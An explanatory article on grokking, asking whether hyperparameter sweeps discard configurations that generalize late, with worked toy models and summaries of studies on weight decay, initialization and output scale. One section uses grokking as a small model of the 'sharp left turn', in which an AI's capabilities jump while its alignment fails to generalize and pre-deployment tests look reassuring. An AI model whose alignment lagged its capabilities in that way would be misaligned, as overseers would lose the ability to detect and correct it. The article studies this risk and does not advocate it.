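# Whether hyperparameter tuning selects against delayed generalization

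## Delayed generalization, hyperparameter tuning and the question between them

A neural network computes its answers using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and changes them in many small steps, each meant to bring the network's answers on a batch of example problems closer to the correct ones. Developers train on these examples so that the network will generalize, which means performing well on problems of the same kind that were not in the training data.

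In most training runs, performance on the training examples and on unseen ones improves more or less together. In some, the network fits its training data early but does well on unseen data only much later, which is called delayed generalization. Grokking is its strong form, in which the network reaches near-perfect accuracy on the training data, stays near chance on unseen data for a long time, and then reaches near-perfect accuracy there too. The literature has grown quickly. *A Survey on Grokking* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026) found 241 papers, after removing duplicates, that cite the first report and use the word "grokking" in their title or abstract.

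Developers routinely tune hyperparameters by trying many training settings and keeping those that give the best results on unseen data. If poor settings cause delayed generalization, and developers discard poor settings, then well-tuned large models should not grok. Whether this argument holds depends on how delays arise and on how developers search in practice.

### The division experiment

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) on a random half of a division table and held back the other half, the validation set, to measure generalization. The table used division modulo 97, which involves only the whole numbers from 0 to 96 and wraps around after 96 as a clock does after 12. Dividing x by y means finding the number that gives x when multiplied by y. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 ×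 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1. With 97 choices for x and 96 for y (y cannot be zero), the table has 9,312 entries.

The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol. It couldn't see digits, so nothing in the input showed that 48 is next to 49, and it could learn any regularity only from the equations. A network can fit such a training set in two very different ways. It can store the 4,656 answers as unrelated facts, which doesn't help with the missing entries, or it can compute the operation, which gives all of them. A random guess is right about once in 97 tries.

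Training accuracy came close to 100 percent in fewer than 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy barely rose until about step 100,000 and came close to 100 percent only near step 1,000,000. At the paper's usual batch size of 512 examples per step, a million steps is about 110,000 passes through the training set. Validation loss (loss is the error measure that training lowers) rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then fell. Bertolotti and Cazzola divide grokking into a memorization phase, a plateau and a generalization phase, though in this run "plateau" describes the validation accuracy better than the validation loss.

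The *delay* of a run is the number of steps, or of epochs (full passes through the training data), between reaching a set training accuracy and reaching a set validation accuracy. It depends heavily on the thresholds chosen. In the division experiment, the delay is close to a million steps if both thresholds are near 100 percent, but about 100,000 if the validation threshold is just above chance. Validation accuracy therefore took roughly nine-tenths of the run to climb from chance to near-perfect. The climb looks abrupt in the published chart largely because the horizontal axis is logarithmic.

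The authors chose the settings behind this curve, the best-known picture of grokking, to make the delay conspicuous. In most of their experiments they used weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights a little at every step, and stopped after 100,000 steps. For the division curve they switched weight decay off and raised the limit to a million steps, with the aim, stated in the appendix, of "emphasizing how late into the optimization process the generalization can begin". Weight decay is the best-known remedy for grokking and was the most effective aid to generalization they found, more than halving the amount of data the network needed compared with most of the alternatives they tried. Under their usual limit, the division run would have ended at about the point where validation accuracy started to rise, and it would have counted as a failure.

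Their other experiments still contain delays. One used S5, the set of all rearrangements of five objects, and trained the network to work out the result of doing one rearrangement after another. When the training set held between 25 and 30 percent of all possible pairs of rearrangements, removing each percentage point of data lengthened the median time to 99 percent validation accuracy by 40 to 50 percent. Over five points, that compounds to between five and eight times as long. The time to fit the training data stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. Power and colleagues report using a longer limit of 500,000 steps for these runs and otherwise keeping their usual settings. They found late generalization typical when the training set was close to the smallest that allowed the network to generalize within the limit. With more data, the training and validation curves ran closer together.

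The delay also varies from run to run, because each run starts from different random weights. Power and colleagues repeated most experiments with three random seeds and the S5 timings with seven, but much of the later literature uses fewer seeds. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, observes that researchers usually report grokking from single training runs. The paper instead measures how often grokking happens across many seeds in a transformer of about 12,000 parameters. Even at that size, grokking was fragile and depended on how much of the table the training set covered.

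### How tuning works

Training changes the weights, but developers set other quantities, called hyperparameters, beforehand. These include the learning rate (which controls how large each step is), the strength of weight decay and the scale of the random initial weights. One complete choice of hyperparameters is a configuration.

To compare configurations, developers split their data. They use the training data to adjust the network's weights and the validation data only to score the trained network. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) also uses held-out examples only to check whether the model has learned a general solution, but calls them test data. Grokking papers use "validation" and "test" more or less interchangeably. When tuning, careful developers keep a third portion, which they call the test data, for one final measurement,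 because the validation data has already influenced their choice of settings and no longer gives an unbiased score.

A sweep trains many configurations and compares their validation scores. The tuning budget is the number of steps that each configuration gets before developers score it. Write B for the budget and A(c, t) for the validation accuracy of configuration c after t steps. The simplest sweep then keeps

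c* = argmax over c of A(c, B),

which is to say the configuration with the highest validation accuracy at step B. Whatever a configuration would have done after step B plays no part in the choice.

Budgets are short because a sweep repeats training for every configuration. Four learning rates combined with three strengths of weight decay make 12 configurations, which take 1.2 million steps in total at 100,000 steps each, or 12 million at the million steps that the division curve needed. Most developers would rather use the extra compute to try more configurations or train a bigger model. The course notes *Benchmarking Optimizers* state that practical tuning always has a limited budget, and that developers typically cannot run the thousands of trials needed to find perfect settings.

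Power and colleagues did some tuning themselves, experimenting on modular addition and S5. They chose one configuration as a compromise between performance on S5 and simplicity, and used it for most of the other operations as well. They did not gradually lower the learning rate, although doing so had helped in some cases. Few papers are this open about where their settings came from. Google's *deep learning tuning playbook*, a guide by five researchers and engineers, says that people rarely document the recipes that work, and that papers gloss over the process to present a cleaner story. Outsiders therefore seldom know which configurations researchers rejected after a sweep, or why.

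### The claim and two objections

The claim at issue is that tuning discards configurations that generalize late, so that models with well-tuned settings should not show long delays.

In a sweep with a budget of 100,000 steps, the division run's configuration would score little better than chance and lose to any configuration that had generalized by then. This would happen even if nobody measured the delay or knew that delays exist. A configuration that never generalizes would get much the same score, so validation accuracy within the budget could not distinguish the two. On the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, for example, Power and colleagues' network fitted its training data but did not generalize within the limit, even when trained on 95 percent of the table. We can't tell from this whether it would have generalized if trained ten times as long, or at all.

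The claim rests on the assumption that settings cause delays, and there is good evidence that settings matter. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced grokking on tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the kind of arithmetic tasks that made it famous. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, drew phase diagrams, which map which settings lead to which kind of learning. But *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) ranks the amount of information in the training data, relative to the model's capacity, as the first factor. It ranks weight decay, learning rate and initialization second, and argues that they cannot produce grokking by themselves when the first factor is favourable. If that is right, a developer with plenty of data might see no delays for a reason that has little to do with tuning, and the absence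 of grokking in a well-tuned model would be weak evidence that tuning removed it.

Even if sweeps work as described, there are two objections to the conclusion. First, developers do not sweep their largest training runs because repeating them costs too much, so at that scale they have no other runs to choose over one that generalizes late. Second, a sweep selects only for what its score measures, so an ability that barely affects the score can develop late even under excellent settings.

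Some published reports support the second objection. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) cites recent work that found grokking during the pretraining of large language models, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. In that work, different capabilities grokked at different times. Pearce and colleagues had raised the possibility in 2023 that the largest models were grokking many things at different speeds, but left the question open.

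### Why AI safety researchers ask

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, and some expect the hardest moment to come abruptly. The term "sharp left turn" comes from Nate Soares's 2022 online essay *A central AI alignment problem*. It refers to a point at which an AI system starts to work really well in domains that are far beyond its training environments and that allow it to reshape the world, while its alignment fails to generalize along with its capabilities. Soares predicts that developers who tested the system before that point would have found its behaviour reassuring.

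No one can produce such an event in a laboratory, but researchers can produce grokking on a single graphics processor as often as they like. Accuracy on unseen problems stays near chance for a long time and then climbs to near-perfect. Training accuracy can't be used to predict the climb, because it levelled off long before. Writers on AI safety have therefore used grokking as a small working model of sudden capability gains, including the sharp left turn. But the comparison is loose. Soares does not mention grokking, and he has in mind mastery of whole fields such as physics and bioengineering, not the missing half of one division table. A network that divides modulo 97 also has nothing that corresponds to alignment.

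A narrower point might carry over, which is that an evaluation in the middle of training can miss an ability that is already developing, and measurements inside the network might reveal it sooner. Research on such measurements belongs to interpretability, the study of what networks learn and how they compute it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, has a section on sudden transitions in training and the internal signs that may precede them. It also lists modular arithmetic in toy models among the subjects of the field's earlier work on transformers.

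How much such work matters for safety depends on whether similar delays occur in the models that companies build. If tuning reliably removes them, grokking occurs mostly in small networks with poorly chosen hyperparameters, and the analogue is a much weaker warning about carefully tuned systems.

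## How training settings determine the length of the delay

Hyperparameters almost certainly affect the length of the delay in small networks. In experiments with one network and one dataset, researchers changed only the learning rate, the weight decay or the size of the initial weights, and the network went from generalizing immediately to generalizing thousands of steps late, or not at all within the run. They have also proved how long the delay must be for one simple kind of model. They agree less about why settings have this effect, and their explanations differ on which settings a developer would have to get right.

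### Four phases of learning

In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu and colleagues trained small networks across a grid of settings and sorted each run into one of four phases.

| Phase | Training accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Validation accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 steps or more |
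| Memorization | Yes | No | Not applicable |
| Confusion | No | No | Not applicable |

Their simplest network added whole numbers from 0 to 9. It represented each number as a point whose position could change during training, added the positions of the two points, and passed the result to a decoder, a small network that turned it into an answer. Ignoring order, there are 55 such sums. The network trained on 45 of them and was validated on the other ten, so a validation accuracy above 90 percent meant getting all ten right.

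Such a network generalizes when its points fall into a regular arrangement. Suppose the training data include 6 + 8 but not 5 + 9. If the points for 5 and 9 add up to the same position as the points for 6 and 8, the decoder receives the same input in both cases and outputs 14 for 5 + 9 without having been trained on it. But a flexible enough decoder can also fit the 45 training answers one by one, wherever the points lie. After that, training on those answers does little to move the points. The length of the delay therefore depends heavily on how flexible the decoder is and how fast it learns compared with the points.

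The decoder's learning rate and weight decay affect whether a model generalizes quickly, generalizes late, memorizes, or fails to fit the training data. Liu and colleagues held the embeddings' learning rate at 0.001, varied the decoder's learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.01, and varied its weight decay from zero to 10 or 20, depending on the loss function. At high decoder learning rates, models with little weight decay memorized the training data, while those with very strong weight decay could not fit even that. Grokking, or delayed generalization, occurred in a band of settings between memorization and comprehension, where models generalized quickly. This held for both addition and a task based on permutations of three objects. They concluded that grokking seems to be "an undesirable phase that stems from improperly tuned hyperparameters".

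The same remedies worked in a transformer trained on addition modulo 53. It grokked when the points and the decoder shared training settings, and it generalized much earlier when the decoder had its own weight decay. Enough dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, eliminated the delay, and the transformer generalized in under 1,000 steps. In the simpler addition network, smaller initial positions and larger batches also favoured comprehension, while weight decay on the points made little difference.

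The borders between these phases are partly set by convention. A run that fits its training data at step 100 and generalizes at step 1,000 counts as comprehension, although it took ten times as long to generalize as to fit. "Memorization" includes runs that would have generalized after step 100,000. The division run of Power and colleagues would fall into this category, because its validation accuracy had barely risen by then. The map therefore doesn't show how many of the runs labeled memorization would have generalized with more training.

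### A delay worked out by hand

A model with only two weights is enough to show how a setting can stretch a delay without limit. It is an illustration and does not describe any real network. Call the weights u and v, and suppose that their correct values are 1 and 0. The training examples happen to depend only on u, while unseen examples depend on both:

training error = (u − 1)²

test error = (u − 1)² + v²

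Let u start at 0 and v at 1. Training uses gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss. Here the loss is half the training error plus the weight decay penalty, (λ/2)(u² + v²). With learning rate η, each step makes two changes:

u becomes u − η(u − 1) − ηλu

v becomes (1 − ηλ)v

Fitting the training data moves u towards 1. At η = 0.1, each step closes about a tenth of the remaining gap, so the model fits its training data within tens of steps. The training data contain no information about v, so only weight decay changes it, shrinking it by the fraction ηλ at each step.

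| λ | Steps until training error is below 0.01 | Steps until test error is below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | about 320 |
| 0.01 | 23 | about 2,300 |
| 0.001 | 22 | about 23,000 |
| 0 | 22 | never |

After t steps v is roughly e^(−ηλt), so v² falls below 0.01 after about 2.3/(ηλ) steps. Cutting λ to a tenth makes this delay ten times as long but barely changes the time to fit the training data. Someone watching only the training error could not tell the last three rows apart.

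At λ = 0.1 the formula gives 230 steps, but the table shows 320 because weight decay also pulls u away from its correct value. With this λ, u settles at 0.909 instead of 1, which leaves an error of 0.008, most of the 0.01 allowed. If λ is greater than 1/9, this error alone exceeds 0.01 and the test error never gets below the threshold. More weight decay therefore shortens the delay up to a point, but slightly beyond that point it prevents the model from reaching the threshold.

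Doubling the learning rate η roughly halves both the time to fit and the time to generalize, so the delay gets shorter in steps but stays about as long relative to the fitting time. The delay also depends on the starting size of v, though less than on λ. At λ = 0.001, starting v at 10 instead of 1 lengthens the delay from 23,000 steps to about 46,000, while starting it at 0.1 leaves almost no delay.

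### A proof for ridge regression

Ridge regression works the same way with many weights. It fits a linear model by minimizing the squared error plus a penalty on the squared weights. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved in *To Grok Grokking* that gradient descent on such a model can go through all the stages of grokking. Their model has more weights (m) than training examples (n). The examples can determine at most n directions in weight space, which leaves at least m − n free, like v.

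Xu and colleagues' proof covers three stages. First, the training error falls quickly, at a rate that depends on the data. The test error stays above a chosen level until long afterwards, and lowering λ can make this delay as long as desired. Eventually the test error also becomes small, provided there are enough training examples. Xu and colleagues say that earlier theoretical work had established parts of this sequence but never all of it in one setting.

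They also bounded the times. Let t₁ be the last step at which the training error is at or above a threshold ε, and t₂ the first step at which the test error is at or below it. When the input features are random draws from a normal distribution, and ηλ is at most 0.01, then with high probability

t₁ ≤ n ln(14mν²/ε) / (2ημ)

t₂ ≥ ln((m − n)ν² / (8mε)) / (2.02ηλ)

Here ν² is the variance of the random initial weights, and μ measures how strongly the training data constrain the direction they constrain least. Weight decay appears only in the bound on t₂. The paper's default values are n = 100, m = 1,000, ν² = 1, η = 1, λ = 0.0001 and ε = 0.01. With these values, the model needs at most about 1,500 steps to fit its training data (taking μ as 0.47, the standard large-sample approximation) and at least about 12,000 to generalize. Halving λ raises the minimum for generalization to about 24,000 steps.

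The times measured in experiments followed the bounds. Generalization time was inversely proportional to λ, fitting time and generalization time both grew logarithmically with the size of the initial weights, and fitting was faster with fewer training examples. Xu and colleagues then trained both layers of a small neural network to output zero for every input, and the settings had qualitatively the same effects.

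They take this to mean that grokking results from specific training conditions, and that developers can avoid it without changing the architecture or the training algorithm. They have proved this for ridge regression. The conclusion is less certain for other networks, because learning to output zero is about the easiest task there is and the theorem assumes error-free training labels. When labels contain noise, their methods no longer give a setting that produces grokking, and a very small λ may prevent generalization altogether.

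For transformers there is evidence of the same dependence on ηλ, but no comparable proof. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, a preprint from March, derive a delay proportional to

ln(‖θ_mem‖² / ‖θ_post‖²) / (ηλ)

where ‖θ‖, the weight norm, is the square root of the sum of all squared weights. The formula compares the norm when the network has memorized its training data with the norm after it has generalized. Across 293 runs, most of them with a one-layer transformer on modular addition, they report that the delay was inversely proportional to λ and to η, with R² values (the share of the variation that a fit accounts for) of 0.97 and 0.92. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, ten seeds gave an average delay of 1,000 steps, during which the squared norm fell from about 3,900 to about 300.

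The constant in their formula is more doubtful. They measured the squared norm shrinking by about 0.14 percent per step, which is more than ηλ (0.1 percent), and attributed the excess to AdamW. AdamW is the optimizer, the rule for turning slopes into weight changes, used in most grokking experiments. But if every weight shrinks by 0.1 percent, its square shrinks by 0.2 percent, so the measured rate is slower than weight decay alone would produce. This changes the predicted length of the delay by a constant factor, but not how it depends on η and λ. The optimizer still matters, because with the same η and λ, plain stochastic gradient descent never fitted the training data. Weight decay shrank the weights to almost nothing first.

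### Large initial weights

In the two-weight model, the delay depends on how far v starts from its correct value. *Omnigrok* extends this idea to whole networks. Liu and colleagues fixed the weight norm at a series of values and trained the network as well as possible at each. Plotted against the norm, the training loss was shaped like an L, flat and close to zero above a certain norm because many different sets of large weights fit the training data. The test loss was shaped like a U, with its lowest point near one particular norm, w_c.

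A network whose initial weight norm w₀ is well above w_c soon fits the training data with weights close to its initial ones, but its norm must still shrink to about w_c before it can generalize. If weight decay causes the shrinking, this takes about ln(w₀/w_c)/(ηλ) steps, the same form as the wait for v. A network that starts below w_c does not need to shrink.

In one experiment, a small network learned to imitate another network of the same shape from 100 examples. When its initial weights were half the standard size, it generalized quickly regardless of the weight decay, λ. At twice the standard size, it failed to generalize without weight decay, generalized late at λ = 0.03, and generalized sooner at λ = 1. The time to reach 95 percent training accuracy was the same for every λ tested, while the time to reach 95 percent test accuracy was inversely proportional to λ.

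Liu and colleagues had to change the usual training setup to produce a delay on ordinary data. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and multiplied the initial weights by a constant, 9 in one set of runs. For film reviews, they used 1,000 examples and initial weights six times the usual size. The film-review network fitted its training data within about 100 steps and started to generalize at around step 1,000, without the sharp jump seen in arithmetic tasks. With standard initial weights, neither the film-review task nor a third task, predicting a property of molecules, showed grokking.

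These results suggest a reason, unrelated to sweeps, why developers seldom see delays. Standard initialization schemes usually start a network at or below w_c, so developers who keep the default initialization avoid this cause of delay. Arithmetic is an exception. A transformer with standard initialization still groks when learning modular addition, because its weights grow while it memorizes and must shrink before it generalizes. When Liu and colleagues held the weight norm constant at 0.8 times its standard initial value, training and validation accuracy rose together and the delay almost vanished.

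The inverse relation between delay and weight decay also has limits. It held over about two orders of magnitude for a transformer on modular addition, but only for λ between roughly 0.1 and 1 on MNIST. Below that range, the MNIST network generalized sooner than the formula predicts, perhaps because training itself tends towards simpler solutions. Very weak weight decay may therefore delay generalization on real images less than the two-weight model suggests.

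### Delays without weight decay

Some networks generalize at λ = 0, although the two-weight model never does. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) reports grokking in networks trained by plain gradient descent with no weight decay. One of these networks learned addition modulo 23 from 90 percent of the addition table. The networks' weight norm rose during training, so shrinking weights can't explain why they grokked.

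One explanation of grokking concerns features, the quantities that a network's inner layers compute from its input. In lazy training, the features hardly change, so the network behaves like a linear model and fits its training data by recombining the features its random initial weights supplied. In rich training, the features adapt to the task. On this account, grokking occurs when a network starts lazily with features that suit the task badly. It can still fit the training examples with them, but it generalizes only after better features have formed.

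A setting that controls this is the output scale α, a number that multiplies the network's output. When α is large, tiny changes to the weights move the output far enough to match the training labels, so the features stay close to their random start. When α is small, the weights have to travel further and the features change early on. (Kumar and colleagues divided the learning rate by α² to keep the first part of training at the same pace.)

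The main test was a task in which the correct answer is the square of one hidden combination of D inputs. A network restricted to its initial features needs a number of training examples proportional to D² to learn this, whereas a network that learns features needs far fewer. Delays appeared when the number of examples was between these two amounts. Raising α lengthened the delays continuously, and lowering it removed them. At very large α the network stayed lazy, meaning close to its initial features, and its final test loss was poor.

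Kumar and colleagues then removed the delay in the MNIST run from *Omnigrok* by lowering α, without changing the size of the initial weights. Lowering α also removed the delay in a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition with AdamW. Because large initial weights also make a network lazy, Kumar and colleagues regard the *Omnigrok* result as a special case of their own. In their two-layer network, the final test loss and the relative change in the weights depended on α multiplied by the square of the initial weight scale, so a change in α could offset a change in the initial weight scale.

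Neither account can explain every case. Ridge regression can grok even though its features are fixed, and networks trained without weight decay can grok while their norm grows. Truong and colleagues prove that the norm must fall from memorization to generalization, but their theorem assumes that λ is greater than zero, so it does not conflict with the runs without weight decay. In both accounts, a fast process can fit the training data, but good performance on unseen data depends on a slow one. Weight decay, initialization scale and output scale change the speed of the slow process or how much it has left to do. A developer who sets weight decay well but starts from very large weights, or uses a very large output scale, may therefore still get a delay.

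Kumar and colleagues give no formula for its length, and they leave open how optimizers such as AdamW contribute.

### How much each setting matters

The largest of these sweeps comes from Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, and covers 384 configurations of a small network with two hidden layers. Half of them learned addition modulo 113 and half division modulo 97. Training broke down in 28 runs, which combined high learning rates with low weight decay. Of the 356 that finished, 297 reached 95 percent test accuracy within the limit of 150,000 steps. For these 297, Kataria fitted the formula

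T ∝ H^(−0.27) D^(−2.04) η^(−0.50) λ^(−0.64)

where T is the step at which test accuracy first exceeds 95 percent, H is the width of the network and D is the fraction of the table in the training set. Raising any of the four makes generalization come sooner. The last column of the table follows from the exponents and the ranges.

| Setting | Range in the sweep | Exponent | Speed-up from one end of the range to the other |
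|---|---|---|---|
| Width H | 128 to 512 | −0.27 | 1.5 times |
| Training fraction D | 0.3 to 0.97 | −2.04 | 11 times |
| Learning rate η | 0.001 to 0.03 | −0.50 | 5.5 times |
| Weight decay λ | 0.1 to 3 | −0.64 | 8.8 times |

In Kataria's sweep, the learning rate η and weight decay λ together change T by a factor of 48, compared with 11 for the data. A developer whose dataset is fixed can therefore still control most of the variation by tuning. Kataria concludes that data matter most, because D has by far the steepest exponent. This is right per doubling, since twice the data brings generalization about four times sooner and twice the weight decay only about 1.6 times sooner. But D cannot exceed 1, while developers often try learning rates and weight decays that differ by a factor of 30 or more.

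The formula is a rough guide. It accounts for 73 percent of the variation in log T, or 82 percent once Kataria allows the settings to modify one another's effects (weight decay, for instance, mattered less when data were plentiful). When he left out one value of a setting and predicted T at that value from the remaining data, the extended formula was typically off by a factor of about 1.5, and by 2.5 or more in a tenth of cases. He ran each configuration with a single random seed, but repeated ten of them with five seeds each and found a typical variation of 8 percent. One configuration with λ = 3 had a variation of 68 percent, and one of its runs did not generalize.

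Kataria's exponents for η and λ are well short of the −1 that Xu and colleagues proved for λ in ridge regression and that Truong and colleagues report for both settings in transformers. Part of the gap probably arises because T counts from the start of training and so includes the time to fit the training data, which in the ridge model hardly depends on λ when λ is small. Between λ = 0.1 and λ = 3, the delay alone fell by more than a factor of ten, while T fell by a factor of 8.8. The fit also leaves out the 59 runs that had not generalized by step 150,000. Many of these had low weight decay, so leaving them out makes the slope for λ look gentler than it is. Kataria also fitted a second kind of model that includes them, but he reports only that the effects point in the same direction. The remaining difference may be real, since his networks are not transformers and the MNIST runs in *Omnigrok*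 also departed from exact inverse proportion.

Kataria's stronger conjecture, that generalization is suppressed "regardless of training duration" below a threshold near λ = 1, rests on those 59 runs. Nearly every configuration with λ of 1 or more generalized, while fewer than 60 percent did at λ = 0.1. But one configuration with λ = 0.3 generalized with all five seeds, after about 1,360 steps on average, which counts against the conjecture. The runs were also limited to 150,000 steps, so they cannot show whether a configuration that failed would have generalized later. Power and colleagues' division run, which needed about a million steps, would have counted as a failure here.

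The 59 runs might not have generalized even with more time. Even at the lowest η and λ in the sweep, weight decay acting alone for 150,000 steps would shrink a weight to less than a millionth of its starting size, far more than generalization requires in the two-weight model. If these networks were still progressing toward generalization, something must have counteracted the decay. The training loss could have done this, because in classification its gradient keeps acting on the weights even after every training answer is correct. Longer runs would settle whether the networks eventually generalize. The sweep shows only that weak weight decay makes generalization later and less frequent within a fixed limit on training steps.

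### When the data leave little to delay

In all of these experiments, the network could fit the training data and still be wrong on other examples. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (October 2026) shows how much this matters. In modular addition, a + b equals b + a, so each equation has a mirror image. When researchers choose half the table at random for training, about half of the validation equations have their mirror image in the training set. The paper instead kept each mirrored pair together in either the training set or the validation set, without changing the size of the training set or any hyperparameter.

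The network grokked with the random split, but with the mirrored split its validation accuracy stayed low in all ten repetitions. Grokking gradually returned as the share of pairs kept together was reduced towards 70 percent. Settings that work for one half of a table therefore may not work for another half of the same size. This is less surprising given that a random half of the table contains at least one version of about three-quarters of the distinct sums, while a mirrored half contains only half of them.

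Here the network had too little information. The paper argues more broadly that hyperparameters alone cannot produce grokking in the opposite case, when the data are informative enough that any weights that fit the training data also do well on the validation data. Earlier results are consistent with this. In *Omnigrok*, the training and test losses had similar shapes with the full set of film reviews, and Liu and colleagues could not create a delay by enlarging the initial weights. Kumar and colleagues note that grokking is impossible with unlimited data, because training and test loss then fall together.

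The two-weight model shows that a setting can lose almost all its effect on the delay when the training data change. Suppose the training examples do contain some information about v, and affect it a tenth as strongly as they affect u. At λ = 0.001, the test error then falls below 0.01 after about 230 steps instead of 23,000, and switching weight decay off adds only three steps.

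## What a search scored on validation data keeps and discards

If bad settings lengthen delays, good settings should shorten them, and developers work hard to find good settings. Sceptics about the relevance of grokking to AI safety argue, in the strongest version of their case, that grokking results from moderately bad training. The settings lead the network to memorize its examples at first, but a weak pressure towards simpler solutions, such as a little weight decay, eventually corrects this. On this view, networks trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST do not normally grok because researchers have tuned their settings extensively, whereas few people have done so for division tables. The developers of an advanced AI system will presumably take at least as much care as the developers of a digit classifier, so the sceptics see little reason to expect findings about grokking to apply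 to it.

The phase diagrams of Liu and colleagues support the first part of this, since changing the settings was enough to remove the delay. They also observe that developers already use the same tools that shorten the delay to prevent overfitting. Someone who adds dropout or weight decay for that purpose may therefore shorten a delay unintentionally. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) class grokking as an edge case that is "not a practical concern in training frontier models". They cite the AI researcher Quintin Pope, who assessed several well-known grokking papers in 2023 and worried that the simplified domains they used would give biased results.

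The argument also requires that configurations that generalize late score badly. A validation score measures the error at the time of scoring and doesn't show when the error fell.

### Which delays the final score penalizes

If a sweep scores each configuration once, at the end of its tuning budget, a configuration that would have generalized later, like the division run, loses to any that already has. If none has generalized yet, they all score near chance, and random variation largely decides the winner. If all of them have, the sweep ranks them only by how low their validation error is at that point.

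The two-weight model, in which only weight decay moves v, can illustrate these cases. With the same learning rate and starting values as before, u settles within about a hundred steps, and the test error after t steps is then approximately

(λ/(1 + λ))² + (1 − ηλ)^(2t)

The left term is the lasting error that weight decay causes in u, and the right term is what remains of v.

| λ | Steps until test error is below 0.01 | Test error at 1,000 steps | Test error at 10,000 steps | Test error at 100,000 steps |
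|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 320 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 0.01 | about 2,300 | 0.135 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.001 | about 23,000 | 0.82 | 0.135 | 0.000001 |

With a budget of 1,000 steps, the sweep keeps λ = 0.1 and discards the two configurations that have not yet generalized, as predicted. With 10,000 steps it keeps λ = 0.01, which takes seven times as long to generalize as λ = 0.1. With 100,000 steps it keeps λ = 0.001, which takes about 70 times as long. All three have generalized by then, and λ = 0.001 has the lowest error because the weakest weight decay leaves the smallest lasting error.

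A configuration also has to beat the others by the deadline. At λ = 0.001, the test error falls below 0.01 at about step 23,000, but it does not fall below the error for λ = 0.01 until about step 46,000. A sweep that ended at step 30,000 would therefore discard λ = 0.001 even though it had generalized.

Trying more values of λ does not change the pattern. Each budget has a best λ, small enough to leave little lasting error but large enough to shrink v in time. It is about 0.04 for 1,000 steps, 0.006 for 10,000 and 0.0008 for 100,000. Runs with these settings generalize after about 600, 3,800 and 28,000 steps. In this model, tuning weight decay on the final score therefore selects runs that generalize six or seven times later for each tenfold increase in the budget.

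### Scores that reward speed

Another option is to rank configurations by the number of steps they need to reach a target, which penalizes delay directly. With a target test error of 0.01, λ = 0.1 ranks first, reaching it in about 320 steps, and a longer budget doesn't change that. If the target is 0.001, λ = 0.1 never reaches it, and λ = 0.01 ranks first at about 3,500 steps. A stricter target can therefore favour a configuration that is slow to reach an easier target.

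Another option is to average the test error over the whole run, so that every step with a high error counts against the configuration. Over 100,000 steps, the averages are about 0.009 for λ = 0.1, 0.005 for λ = 0.01 and 0.05 for λ = 0.001, so λ = 0.001 comes last despite having the best final score. Searches that drop weak runs partway through, such as successive halving, also favor configurations that improve quickly, because a configuration must score well at each intermediate check.

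Developers who score only the final result may still select for speed through their choice of training budget, since a short budget excludes configurations that generalize late. A longer budget gives less protection against delayed generalization. A developer who trains every configuration for 100,000 steps gives late generalizers more of a chance than one who trains each for 1,000.

### Whether later generalization means lower error

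The two-weight model favours delay because the configurations that generalize later also end with lower errors. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) found the same relation with penalties other than weight decay. In one experiment, they tried to recover a list of 100 numbers, only five of them nonzero, from 30 measurements, each a weighted sum of the whole list. Many lists fit the 30 measurements exactly, so they added an ℓ1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the numbers' absolute values and favours lists with many zeros.

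With a learning rate of 0.1 and a penalty strength of 0.00001, the error on the measurements fell to about a millionth early in training, but the recovered list came close to the true one only much later. Across runs, the time to recovery was inversely proportional to the product of the learning rate and the penalty strength, and the remaining error was proportional to that product. With strong penalties, the error leveled off early at a higher value.

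Notsawo and colleagues found much the same when filling in a ten-by-ten table from 70 of its entries, using a penalty that favours tables with a simple structure. A few runs at the weakest penalty settings did not fit the pattern, which they attributed to insufficient training. A sweep with that training budget would have discarded those runs, although the trend suggests they would eventually have reached the lowest errors. The lay summary of *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* describes this as a trade-off between better generalization and longer training, and adds that grokking is sometimes necessary to reach an optimal solution.

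Part of this trade-off probably comes from the optimizer. At every step, the ℓ1 penalty moves each number towards zero by the same amount, the learning rate times the penalty strength. A number that should be zero therefore keeps overshooting and stays only within about that distance of zero. Lowering the learning rate near the end of training should reduce the overshooting, so a developer might get a low error without starting from such a weak penalty.

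The two-weight model also overstates the advantage of weak weight decay, because its training labels contain no errors. Suppose that errors in the labels shift the value of u that best fits the training data by a random amount with mean zero and variance σ². Averaged over such shifts, the lasting error becomes

(λ² + σ²)/(1 + λ)²

which is smallest at λ = σ². If the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.1, the best λ is 0.01 even with an unlimited budget, and λ = 0.001 is worse on average at every budget. Noise thus puts a limit on how long a delay the final score can favour. Real datasets almost always contain some, so the steady lengthening of the winner's delay with the budget should stop somewhere.

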